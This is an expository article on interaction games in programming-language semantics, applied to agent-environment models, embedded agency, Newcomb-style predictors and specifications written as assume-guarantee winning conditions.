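# Interaction games as models of the boundary between an agent and its environment

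## Agents inside their environments, and environments that predict them

An interaction game is a set of permitted sequences of moves between a system and its surroundings. Programming-language theorists use such games to describe what programs do. The program is one player, and whatever runs it or supplies its input is the other. The program's meaning is how it responds to the other player's moves. For example, a program that squares numbers waits to be called, requests a number, receives 7 and returns 49.

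Two facts complicate using interaction games to specify how an AI agent should behave, though the games seem a natural fit because such an agent also acts on its surroundings and gets a response. The agent is part of the world it acts on, and that world may contain people or programs that can predict what it will do. These facts matter little when a program plays chess, but may matter for a company's software agent that can alter the machines it runs on and sometimes negotiates with a copy of itself.

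### The dualistic model and AIXI

Most formal work on AI agents starts from a loop. In each round, the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that the agent tries to accumulate. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call this model dualistic and state its assumptions: the agent is distinct from the environment and influences it only through actions, and the environment has no other information about the agent. They think these assumptions hold for an algorithm that plays chess or Go, which would explain why AI researchers use them so widely.

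The standard example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn to act in any computable environment. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, pictured agent and environment as two Turing machines, that is, abstract computers, which share two tapes. The agent writes its actions y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on along one tape. The environment writes perceptions x₁, x₂, x₃ along the other, and each perception includes a reward. Whatever else the machines do happens on private tapes. If p is the agent's program and q the environment's, then

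p(x₁ … xₖ₋₁) = y₁ … yₖ  and  q(y₁ … yₖ) = x₁ … xₖ.

The agent's next action depends on the perceptions so far, and the next perception the environment sends depends on the actions so far, including the latest one. The function p is the agent's policy. In game terms, p is a strategy, a rule for answering every history of moves, and q is the environment's counter-strategy.

AIXI is not given q. It considers every program that could be q and gives a program of length l bits the weight 2⁻ˡ, so shorter programs count for more. It drops the programs that disagree with what it has perceived, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over its remaining lifespan, assuming it will keep choosing this way. No computer can do this calculation, so AIXI is a definition of ideal behaviour, not a design. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as its formal account of a general agent,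 while acknowledging a significant gap between the theory and current AI practice.

The two-tape picture affects what AIXI can believe about itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. They repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is simulating the player. AIXI also cannot appear in its own list of possible worlds, because the list holds only computable environments and AIXI is uncomputable. This excludes any environment that contains a second AIXI.

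*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why enlarging the list is hard. Suppose two agents each keep a list of policies that the other might follow, and each plans a best response to its list. The first agent's best response may be missing from the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore the second agent's own best response, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Wyeth and Hutter favour a known fix that uses a special kind of oracle to put AIXI on the same level of computability as the worlds it considers. The modified agent still needs unlimited computing power.

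### What makes an agent embedded

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pixels, so he can consider what each input would lead to and choose the best. Emmy lives in the world she acts on. She has no such function because her own choice is one more fact about the environment, and it's unclear what it would mean for her to compare the action she takes with the ones she doesn't. The paper lists four features of agents like Emmy.

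- They have no well-defined input and output channels. An AI system draws power, gives off heat and leaves a copy of its program on a disk, and each of these connects it to its surroundings although no designer labelled it an action or an observation.
- They are smaller than their environment. Bayesian reasoning begins with a collection of complete hypotheses about the world, and an agent of this kind cannot store even one.
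- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves, so their own workings become part of the subject matter.
- They consist of parts similar to those of the environment. Whatever can damage, copy or edit other objects can do the same to the agent.

The features overlap, as Demski and Garrabrant stress. An agent can improve itself because it has parts to improve. An environment much larger than the agent can contain copies of it, and the channels then can't be cleanly defined, because one copy's decision is evidence about what the others decide. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the difference in size computationally. The environment's state fully defines the agent and its dynamics simulate the agent, so the environment must have more capacity than any agent inside it.

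"Embedded" has an unrelated meaning in engineering, where an embedded system is software inside a device such as a washing machine or a car. A thermostat's controller is embedded in this sense, yet a dualistic model with temperature coming in and a valve setting going out describes its job well. A chatbot in a data centre isn't built into a device in this way, but it is still an embedded agent. The word's meaning also varies within AI theory. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a longer exposition of AIXI, calls it an agent "embedded in an unknown environment", meaning only that the agent acts in one. Strictly, any physical machine that is an agent is an embedded agent. Dualism is a property of models, and a dualistic model of an embedded agent does no harm until the things it omits affect the outcome.

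### Newcomb's problem and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In two old puzzles, the omitted things affect the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb devised the first, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

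| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing compares the payoffs within each column. The box is already full or empty, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more. The case for one-boxing uses the predictor's record. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets its accuracy at 99%, so one-boxers receive $990,000 on average and two-boxers receive $11,000. With these sums, one-boxers come out ahead on average once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

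Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% favoured two-boxing, 21.3% favoured one-boxing, and nearly half chose neither. Defenders of two-boxing reply that one-boxers do better on average only because the problem rewards irrational people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes, they can accept that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake once the boxes are on the table. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to which boxes an agent will take, not to how it reasons, and that any agent is free to be a predictable one-boxer.

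The second puzzle is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program. The copies cannot communicate, and each must output "cooperate" or "defect". In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. These payoffs match the table above, with "the copy cooperates" replacing "the predictor foresaw one-boxing". The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that such a dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player. José Luis Bermúdez has disputed the equivalence, and Céspedes (2013) defends it in *There are replicas and replicas*.

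The argument for defecting is again that the other copy will do whatever it does, and defection adds $1,000 in either case. The argument for cooperating is that two runs of one deterministic program on the same input must end the same way, so only two of the four outcomes are possible, and mutual cooperation is the better of them. If the program uses random numbers, the two runs can differ, which weakens this argument. The situation is less far-fetched for AI systems than for people. Meulemans and colleagues point out that several AIs may be instances of one base model, and that agents with no common origin may still arrive at similar solutions to similar tasks.

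The being who fills the box and the second copy are both predictors in a broad sense, meaning parts of the environment whose behaviour depends on what the agent does, would do, or is programmed to do. The disagreement is mainly about what "depends" means.

### Causal and logical dependence

An environment depends causally on an agent when the agent affects it through its moves. We can test for this by changing one of the agent's earlier moves, keeping the environment's rule the same, and seeing whether a later response changes. Hutter's equation for q allows only this kind of dependence, because it makes the k-th perception a function of the first k actions. Two agents that have made the same k moves will therefore get the same response, or the same probabilities for each response if the environment involves chance, even if their programs are quite different.

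Logical dependence holds between two things because they compute the same or related facts, with no move passing between them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, an observer can be fairly sure the other will display the same answer for that sum, although neither sends the other a signal. Their term, "subjunctive dependence", is wider because it also covers a scribe who copies down what a calculator shows. The scribe depends on the calculator through a signal, so this dependence is causal in the sense above.

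In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's program but not causally on its act. Let f be the agent's program and f(boxes) its output when it faces the boxes. Yesterday the predictor worked out f(boxes) from a model of the agent and filled the opaque box only if the output was to take that box alone. Today the agent runs f and acts on the result. If a bystander forced the agent to take both boxes at the last moment, the opaque box would still hold whatever the predictor left in it. But if the agent had been running another program g all along, one that two-boxes where f one-boxes, the predictor would have left the box empty. Neither agent has moved when the predictor acts, so a dualistic model that keeps the events in this order must give the opaque box the same fixed contents, or the same fixed chance of being full, for both f and g.

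Ordinary causes do run from the agent's past to the box, as a defender of two-boxing can fairly object, because the predictor must have learned about f somehow, by inspection or long observation. But the predictor got only a description of the program from those causes. It still had to compute what the program outputs for these boxes, and the agent later computes the same thing again. Yudkowsky and Soares add a case with no shared history, in which humans and aliens have discovered arithmetic independently and built calculators that agree.

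Logical dependence is also more than correlation. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts both fond of cats and ill. Petting a kitten is then evidence of infection, but the parasite does not predict anyone's decision, and avoiding the kitten does not prevent infection. In their formal model this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem: a hidden state s (infected or not, box full or not) is correlated with the action a but not caused by it. Evidential decision theorists evaluate an action using P(s | a), the probability of the hidden state given the action, so they one-box and leave the kitten alone. Causal decision theorists use P(s), which the action does not change, so they two-box and pet the kitten. Neither formula includes the reason s and a are correlated. Someone who wants to one-box and also pet the kitten must add that information separately, for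 example by including the output of the agent's algorithm in the causal model as a fact that influences both prediction and choice, as the Alignment Forum's article *Newcomb's Problem* suggests.

That addition creates a problem, because a deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, and asking what would follow from a different output means reasoning from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory. In the five-and-ten problem, such reasoning can lead an agent that proves theorems about itself to take a $5 bill over a $10 one.

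The simplest interaction game connects an agent to its world as Hutter's two tapes do. One player moves, the other responds, and nothing else passes between them. An embedded agent also interacts with the world in ways that aren't listed as moves. It is too small to model the whole world, and it may share that world with copies of itself and with predictors whose behaviour is linked to its own only by computation. Which of these features can a formalism express if the agent and the world can only exchange moves?

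## How an interaction game is built: moves, strategies and composition

Game semantics is the branch of programming-language theory that treats each data type as a game and each program as a way of playing it. Researchers now use many kinds of games, some of them intricate, but *Semantics of Interaction* (Abramsky, 2018) gives a version that takes only a few lines to define. The text began as notes for a 1995 summer school, and it already contains most of what matters for agents and environments.

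Theorists call the system Player and its surroundings Opponent. Opponent need not be hostile, since someone who types a sum into a calculator is the calculator's Opponent. Many other models of computation describe a system by itself and need additions to express interaction, whereas a game includes the environment from the start. Two players are enough even when there are many participants, because everyone except the system can count as one environment. In Abramsky's example, Tom, Tim and Tony are talking in a room. From Tom's point of view, he is the system and Tim and Tony are his environment, while from Tim's, the environment is Tom and Tony.

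### Where the games come from

Logicians used such games before computer scientists did. The historical notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Games, Full Abstraction and Full Completeness* (2017) go back to Paul Lorenzen, who described proofs as dialogues around 1960, and to André Joyal, who worked out how to connect winning strategies in 1977. In 1992 Andreas Blass published a game interpretation of linear logic, a logic that keeps count of how often a proof uses each assumption. *Resource modalities in game semantics* (2007) describes his games as an early predecessor of linear logic. Blass's way of connecting strategies had a flaw, which Abramsky and Jagadeesan (2013) repaired in *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic*, a report first issued in 1992.

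Researchers then extended game models to programming languages in 1993. Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria (2013), in *Full Abstraction for PCF*, date their results to June and September of that year. PCF is a small language for computing with numbers, truth values and functions. Hyland and Ong (2000), in *On Full Abstraction for PCF*, and Hanno Nickau independently reached very similar results at about the same time. They all sought a "fully abstract" model, in which two pieces of program have the same meaning exactly when swapping one for the other never changes the result of a larger program.

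### Games and plays

A game in Abramsky's sense has three parts:

- a set of moves;
- a labelling, which marks each move as Player's or Opponent's;
- a set of plays, which are the finite sequences of moves that the game permits.

In every play the two sides alternate, and Opponent moves first. The set of plays must also be prefix-closed, meaning that if it contains a sequence, it contains every initial part of that sequence, including the empty play ε. The plays therefore form a tree in which each position is a node and the permitted next moves are the branches leaving it.

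The Boolean game, which represents a single truth value, has three moves. Opponent can make the request "?", and Player can answer "true" or "false". Its plays are

ε,  ?,  ? true,  ? false.

No move can follow an answer. The game for natural numbers has the same shape, with one possible answer for each number. Other games can continue forever. In the game for streams of bits, Opponent requests a bit, Player supplies one, Opponent requests another, and so on. Each play is still a finite sequence, so the game represents an infinite run only by its finite initial parts.

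### Strategies

A strategy determines what Player does within what the game allows. Abramsky represents a strategy σ as a set of plays of even length, which are the plays where Player has just replied or nobody has moved yet. The set must meet three conditions, in which s is a play, a is a move by Opponent, and b and c are replies by Player.

1. ε is in σ.
2. If sab is in σ, then so is s.
3. If sab and sac are both in σ, then b = c.

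Condition 2 means that Player can only reach a position by following σ all the way there. Condition 3 makes the strategy deterministic, since the same history and move by Opponent always get the same reply. A function pairs each input with one output, and a strategy does this repeatedly, with each reply depending on the whole exchange so far. Abramsky describes strategies as "(partial) functions extended in time".

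"Partial" matters because none of the conditions forces Player to reply. The Boolean game therefore has three strategies:

- {ε, ? true}, the value true;
- {ε, ? false}, the value false;
- {ε}, in which the request never gets an answer.

If a program should return a truth value but runs forever, theorists call its meaning undefined and write it ⊥.

A strategy may use the entire history, but many need less. Abramsky and colleagues interpret PCF programs with history-free strategies, in which each reply depends only on Opponent's latest move. Hyland and Ong use "innocent" strategies, in which Player's reply depends on a view, the part of the history that currently matters to the exchange. These restrictions limit strategies to the behaviours that programs in a given language can have. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, a strategy that isn't innocent can model a program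 with stored memory.

Abramsky and Jagadeesan define a counter-strategy, which is a rule for Opponent, by exchanging the two players in the conditions for a strategy. They show that a strategy and a counter-strategy together determine exactly one play. It starts from ε with the move that the counter-strategy prescribes, followed by the strategy's reply, and continues in alternation. The play is finite if one side runs out of replies, and infinite otherwise.

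### Two games side by side

The simplest way to build a game for a larger system is to put two games side by side. The tensor product A ⊗ B has all the moves of A and all the moves of B, each with its original label. Its plays are the alternating sequences in which the A-moves alone form a play of A and the B-moves alone form a play of B.

Under these rules, only Opponent can switch from one game to the other. At the start, Opponent is due to move in both. If Opponent moves in A, Player is due in A while Opponent is still due in B, so Player can reply only in A. After that reply, Opponent is again due in both games and can move in either.

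Two strategies, σ on A and τ on B, combine into a strategy σ ⊗ τ that answers each A-move as σ does and each B-move as τ does. Abramsky (2016), in *Information, Processes and Games*, illustrates this with two chess players at separate boards. A wall keeps each player from seeing the other's board, but their shared opponent can see both and use what happens on one when moving on the other.

The rules of the tensor game allow a strategy to use what happens in one game to choose its moves in the other. For example, when two Boolean games are played side by side, a strategy can answer "true" to whichever request comes first and "false" to the other. This strategy is deterministic and obeys every rule, but it cannot be written as σ ⊗ τ, because its answer in one game depends on what has happened in the other. A model of two components that do not communicate therefore needs a separate strategy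 for each, combined as σ ⊗ τ.

### A game with an input and an output

A program that turns an A into a B plays two games at once, with a different role in each. The game A ⊸ B, called linear implication, has the same moves as A ⊗ B, but the labels on the A side are reversed. Blass, in *Is game semantics necessary?*, explains the reversal in terms of clients and servers. The provider of a function from A to B acts as a server of B, delivering a result on request, and to do so it must also act as a client of A and request the input.

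Reversing the labels gives Player the right to switch between A and B. Opponent has to open in B because A now begins with a move by Player. From then on, Player can reply in B or go to A, while Opponent can only respond where Player last moved. Blass argues that Player should have this right because whoever evaluates a function should choose when to look at its argument.

Negation is a small example. The strategy *not* plays the game that has one Boolean game as input and another as output, and one of its plays goes like this:

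| Step | Input game | Output game | Whose move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | ? | Opponent |
| 2 | ? | | Player |
| 3 | true | | Opponent |
| 4 | | false | Player |

If Opponent supplies "false" at step 3, Player answers "true" at step 4. A table of inputs and outputs would record only the two end results, but the strategy also records that the program requests its input before answering. Two programs that return "true" for both "true" and "false" can differ in this respect, because one may answer at once while the other requests its input and then ignores it. When the input is ⊥, the first program still returns "true" and the second never returns.

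### The copycat strategy

The game A ⊸ A has a strategy that requires no knowledge of A. Abramsky illustrates it with a novice who plays chess against two grandmasters, taking Black against Nigel Short and White against Garry Kasparov. Short opens. The novice makes Short's move on Kasparov's board, waits for Kasparov's reply, and makes that reply on Short's board. Continuing this way, the novice plays the same game from both sides, and so either wins one board and loses the other or draws both. Two players are said to have tried this against Alexander Alekhine in the 1920s. He realised what they were doing and offered one of them a tempting sacrifice. That player stopped copying to take it, and Alekhine won both games.

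The copycat strategy on A ⊸ A is the set of even-length plays in which the two copies of A match after every Player move. Player can always repeat Opponent's move in the other copy because the roles are reversed between the two copies.

The copying strategy also depends on having exactly one board to copy to for each board it copies from. Suppose a grandmaster opens on two boards and the novice opens on only one. After the novice has copied the opening from the first board, the grandmaster on the second can open differently, and the novice has no free board on which to try that move. The "linear" in linear implication refers to this limit. Player can use the input only once, so a program that needs its input several times requires another construction, which makes games reusable.

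### Composition

Suppose σ is a strategy on A ⊸ B and τ is a strategy on B ⊸ C. The output of σ has the type that τ takes as input, so the two can be connected. Abramsky defines their composition in two stages.

The first stage is parallel interaction, which collects all sequences of moves from A, B and C in which the A- and B-moves form a play of σ and the B- and C-moves form a play of τ. Each move in B is a Player move for the strategy that makes it and an Opponent move for the other, so each strategy becomes part of the other's environment.

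The second stage is hiding, which deletes the B-moves from these sequences. What remains is a strategy on A ⊸ C, written σ;τ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry uses the example of two copies of a module that adds one to a number. With the three number games labelled N₁, N₂ and N₃, the first module plays N₁ ⊸ N₂ and the second plays N₂ ⊸ N₃. For an input of 7, the full exchange is as follows.

| Step | Move | Game | Made by | After hiding |
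|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? | N₃ | environment | stays |
| 2 | ? | N₂ | second module | disappears |
| 3 | ? | N₁ | first module | stays |
| 4 | 7 | N₁ | environment | stays |
| 5 | 8 | N₂ | first module | disappears |
| 6 | 9 | N₃ | second module | stays |

At step 1 the environment requests a result. The second module needs an input, so at step 2 it sends a request in N₂, which reaches the first module as an opening move by Opponent. The first module also needs an input, so at step 3 it sends a request to the environment. The numbers then travel back. After hiding, the play is a request for output, a request for input, 7, and 9, which is how a single module that adds two would behave.

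The exchange branches only where the environment has a choice, because the switching rules let only one party move at a time and each module's strategy determines its reply. Abramsky's Covering Lemma states that, for given σ and τ, each visible play comes from exactly one full sequence. Someone who knows both strategies can therefore reconstruct the hidden moves from the visible ones, but knowing only σ;τ is generally not enough.

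*The Qualitative Collapse of Concurrent Games (Extended Version)* (2024) deals with games whose events need not form a single alternating sequence. Even in these games, two strategies can synchronise only if they play the same events in the same order.

Composition is also associative. When three strategies form a chain, connecting the first two and then adding the third gives the same result as connecting the last two and then adding the first. Composition in Blass's version was not associative, because his rules made Player open in both halves of a tensor product at once when Player was due to open in both. Abramsky and Jagadeesan give a chain of three strategies for which one grouping yields a strategy that moves only in the last game, and the other yields one that moves only in the first. A model of a world with many parts needs associativity, because otherwise its predictions would depend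 on the order in which the modeller assembled the parts.

### Endless hidden exchanges

Composing two strategies that always reply can produce a strategy that doesn't. Abramsky leaves finding an example to the reader, with the hint to use the hidden game. One solution uses a game in which Opponent plays "ping" and Player plays "pong", alternating forever. Let σ be the strategy that answers every "ping" with "pong". Let τ be a strategy that takes this game as its input and must return a truth value to the environment. When the environment requests the value, τ sends "ping", and it sends "ping" again after each "pong" without ever returning the value.

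Neither component gets stuck, since each has a reply to everything it receives. But all the moves after the first request take place in the hidden game. An outside observer sees the request but no reply, so the composite is {ε}, the undefined strategy ⊥. Theorists call such an exchange divergence, or "infinite chattering".

A composite can also be undefined because a request gets no answer. If the input to *not* is ⊥, *not* sends its request, receives no answer, and returns nothing. After hiding, this is the same strategy as the endless exchange of "ping" and "pong". The composite therefore doesn't show whether a component has stopped or two components are exchanging messages forever, a distinction an engineer would want to make. One can exclude divergence by specifying which infinite plays count as wins and admitting only winning strategies, which never produce an endless hidden exchange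 when composed.

### The agent-environment loop as a game

The agent-environment loop used in AI research can be described in almost the same terms. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts from an interface, which consists of a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. A history is an alternating sequence of the two. The agent and the environment are each a function of the history so far, as in Hutter's model, but here the functions give probabilities for the next action and the next observation, respectively.

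| Agent-environment loop | Interaction game |
|---|---|
| Action | Player's move |
| Observation, with any reward it carries | Opponent's move |
| History | Play |
| Policy | Strategy |
| Environment | Counter-strategy |
| One run of the loop | The play that the two determine |

As an illustration, let a controller receive the observations "cold" and "warm" and choose between the actions "on" and "off" for a heater. Its policy is to switch the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm". The room's counter-strategy is to open with "cold" and afterwards to return "warm" whenever the last two actions were both "on", and "cold" otherwise. Together they determine one infinite play:

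cold on cold on warm off cold on cold on warm off …

The controller's strategy is history-free, since it needs only the latest observation. The room's is not, since it needs two past actions.

Who moves first is a matter of convention. In Hutter's two-tape model the agent acts first, and Abel and colleagues adopt the same order purely for convenience. Abramsky's games require Opponent to move first, but a "start" move with no content satisfies this requirement.

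Two other differences are more substantial. Abramsky's strategies are deterministic, while the agents and environments of Abel and colleagues can be random. One way to reconcile the two is to make all random draws before play begins, so that each outcome gives an ordinary deterministic strategy. A strategy may also stop responding, whereas an agent in the loop always acts.

The two formats also differ in that a function on all histories specifies an action even after histories that the agent's policy would never produce, whereas a strategy contains only plays in which Player has followed it throughout. The controller's strategy contains no play that begins "cold off", so it does not specify what the controller would do next after such a start.

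Abel and colleagues also point out that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The room above could be an agent that reads heater settings and outputs temperatures, and the controller could be its environment. An agent's empowerment measures how much its actions can influence what it later observes, and its plasticity measures how much its observations can influence what it later does. They use the symmetry to show that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) likewise treats the two as mirrored channels over one interface, where one predicts observations from actions and the other predicts actions from observations.

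Game semantics has had this symmetry from the beginning. Reversing every label in a game A gives its dual, written A^⊥, and reversing them again gives back A. In 1980 the computer scientist Robin Milner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, wanted to represent the observer of a machine as another machine. But the symmetry concerns only the form of the two sides. The definitions don't require the environment to be larger than the agent or to contain it.

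### Moves are the only connection

Like the environment in Hutter's model, a counter-strategy responds only to the moves made so far. Suppose a second controller behaves like the one above, except that it leaves the heater on after "warm". The room returns "cold", "cold" and "warm" to both controllers. Its response can differ only after the third action, when one controller has switched the heater off and the other has not. The second controller was always going to leave the heater on at that point, but this doesn't affect the room until it happens. Likewise, in any composition, a component's code has an effect only through the moves it produces, including hidden moves, which can carry influence from one component to another.

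The definition of composition also treats σ and τ as independent choices. Any strategy on A ⊸ B can be connected to any strategy on B ⊸ C, and replacing one doesn't change the other. This independence allows combinations that can't occur in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two programs each play their own Boolean game, answering "true" to cooperate or "false" to defect. Each game has three strategies, including never answering, so there are nine combinations σ ⊗ τ. If both programs are runs of one deterministic program on the same input, only three are possible: both cooperate, both defect, or neither answers. The tensor product still contains all nine, so whoever builds the model has to add the requirement that σ and τ be the same.

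A modeller can also choose a counter-strategy to fit a particular agent, for instance one that contains a working copy of σ and uses it to predict what σ will do. The modeller makes this choice outside the game, before play begins. If another strategy σ′ then replaces σ, the counter-strategy still uses its copy of σ to predict what σ would do.

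## Writing a specification as a winning condition

The rules of a game determine which moves are legal, but a legal strategy can still be useless. A program that should report whether a number is prime can answer "false" every time without breaking any rule of the Boolean game. A game that specifies an agent therefore also needs a winning condition, which is the set of plays that count as success for Player. The agent is correct if its strategy wins against every counter-strategy. Abramsky treats this as a logical notion of correctness, in which winning strategies have the role that proofs have in ordinary logic.

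### Winning against every environment

In Abramsky's version, a game includes a set W of infinite plays that Player wins. A strategy is winning if it always has a reply when Player is due to move and if every infinite play that follows the strategy is in W. The first condition covers finite plays, so W doesn't need to include them. In *Imperative Programs as Proofs via Game Semantics*, a 2013 paper that uses similar games, the last player to move wins a finite play, so a player who gets stuck loses.

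For a game A ⊸ B, which has an input side A and an output side B, the winning set has an if-then form. If the play in A is finite or a win in A, the play in B must be a win in B. This rule excludes endless hidden exchanges such as "ping" and "pong". If that infinite play is in W, the strategy that keeps sending "ping" loses, because the play on its input side is a win and it still produces no output. If the play is not in W, the strategy that answers "pong" loses. So the two strategies can't both be winning, and the same reasoning applies to any other pair.

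*A Survey of Computability Logic* (Japaridze, 2016) treats a computational task as a game between Machine and Environment. The task is computable if some machine wins against every possible environment. Every run has a winner, including finite runs. In the game of adding one to a number, Machine wins if the run ends before Environment sends a number, because there is nothing to answer yet. If Environment sends 7, Machine loses unless it answers 8. A player who makes an illegal move loses.

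Machine must follow an algorithm, while Environment can do anything. Japaridze's examples of environments include a capricious user, the blind forces of nature and the devil. The restriction on Machine makes some otherwise easy games unwinnable. Suppose Environment names a program and Machine must answer whether it ever halts. Every program either halts or doesn't, so each program Environment could name has a winning answer, but no algorithm can give that answer for every program.

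### Assumptions about the environment

Few useful agents can win against every environment. The heater controller, for example, cannot warm a room whose windows are all open. Researchers in reactive synthesis, which is the automatic construction of programs that interact continually with their surroundings, therefore write specifications in two parts:

Ass → Gua.

Ass is an assumption about the environment, and Gua is the guarantee that the agent must provide. Player wins every play in which the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. Suppose the guarantee is that the room becomes warm again and again, and the assumption is that it becomes warm whenever the heater has been on for two rounds in a row. With this assumption, a controller that keeps the heater on while the room is cold wins, because after two rounds either the room becomes warm or the assumption fails.

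*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses the current definition of a contract as a pair of sets of behaviours, the assumption and the guarantee. A component implements the contract if each of its behaviours that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies such contracts to agents built on language models. In its example, the contract for an agent that issues refunds assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information and guarantees that the agent stays within the authorised limit.

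The if-then form has a known defect: the system can satisfy it by making the assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a football coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep this promise without winning, by injuring a player shortly before the end. In the paper's formal example, a system must grant every request in the next time step, on the assumption that requests keep coming but no request is repeated before a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment can't keep both parts of the assumption, so the system wins.

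Bloem and colleagues also point out that the specification requires nothing of the system once an assumption has failed. An air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals could stop serving planes altogether when 100 or more arrive at once, and still meet its specification. They review several repairs and find that each fails to meet at least one of their goals, which include helping the environment satisfy the assumptions and doing as well as possible when it doesn't.

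### Why a predictor might be harmless

A specification that covers every environment seems to leave nothing for a predictor to exploit. The argument goes as follows.

1. A strategy σ meets the specification only if it wins against every counter-strategy.
2. A predictor can affect the agent only through the moves listed in the game.
3. Once σ is fixed, the predictor's behaviour is therefore a rule for answering histories of moves. Such a rule is a counter-strategy, however much knowledge of σ went into choosing it.
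4. "Every counter-strategy" includes this one, so σ wins against the predictor.

For example, suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of twelve, and whoever takes the last match wins. Opponent moves first, and Player always removes enough matches to bring the round's total to four, so Player takes the last match in the third round. Reading Player's program lets Opponent predict every reply, but that doesn't help because no sequence of moves beats the program.

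When a specification must hold in the worst case, an environment that knows the agent's program has no advantage over one that guesses correctly by luck. Suppose an agent releases a file to anyone who types 7294, and its specification is that no intruder ever gets the file. A predictor that has read the agent's program types 7294 at once. But the agent would fail the specification even without the predictor, because the specification must also hold against an intruder who happens to type 7294 as a first guess. An agent whose safety depends on a secret can meet only a weaker specification, which either assumes that the environment doesn't know the secret or allows a small probability of failure. If the specification assumes that the environment doesn't know the secret, this argument doesn't cover a predictor that does.

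The argument also fails if the predictor can affect the agent other than through the listed moves. A predictor that edits the agent's program changes σ, which no counter-strategy can do. The argument fails too if the set of counter-strategies leaves out the predictor. For instance, a specification that covers only environments with less memory than the agent doesn't cover a predictor that stores a complete copy of the agent. Japaridze's definition avoids this second problem by placing no limits on Environment, but it still assumes that the two players interact through moves that both can observe.

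### Strategies that use chance

Randomised strategies need more care. Suppose Opponent writes down a guess, "left" or "right". Player then hides a coin in one hand without seeing the guess, and wins if the guess is wrong. Always choosing the same hand loses if Opponent guesses that hand. If Player chooses at random with equal chances, it wins with probability 1/2 against either guess.

A predictor that has read this program learns that the choice is random, and the probability stays at 1/2. A predictor that can also foresee the random draw wins every time. To see where the argument breaks down, imagine that Player makes the draw r before play begins and then follows the deterministic strategy σᵣ. Two claims about σᵣ are easy to confuse:

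- for every counter-strategy τ, the probability that σᵣ beats τ is at least 1/2;
- with probability at least 1/2, σᵣ beats every counter-strategy τ.

The first claim is true in this game, but the second is false because each σᵣ loses to one of the two guesses. Only the second claim would protect Player against a predictor that foresees the draw, because such a predictor can choose a different τ for each r.

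Even a guarantee of winning with probability 1 isn't enough. Suppose the players repeat the game forever, with a new envelope each time, and Player wins if Opponent makes at least one wrong guess. A random Player wins with probability 1 against any ordinary counter-strategy, because the chance of n correct guesses in a row is 2⁻ⁿ. But Player always loses to a predictor that foresees the draws. Such a predictor is possible if the agent is a computer program, because programs commonly get their "random" numbers from a deterministic generator, and anyone with the generator's starting value can reproduce them.

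A randomised strategy is safe from this kind of predictor if every possible draw gives Player a deterministic strategy that wins against everything, but then Player didn't need to randomise.

### The worst case in Newcomb's problem

The argument so far shows that a predictor can't take away a deterministic agent's guarantee, as long as the game includes all of the predictor's influence. It doesn't show that the guarantee is worth aiming for. Newcomb's problem separates these two questions. An agent that cares only about its worst-case payoff would compare the strategies by the smallest payoff each can yield.

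| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Guaranteed, whatever the box holds | Guaranteed if the prediction is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

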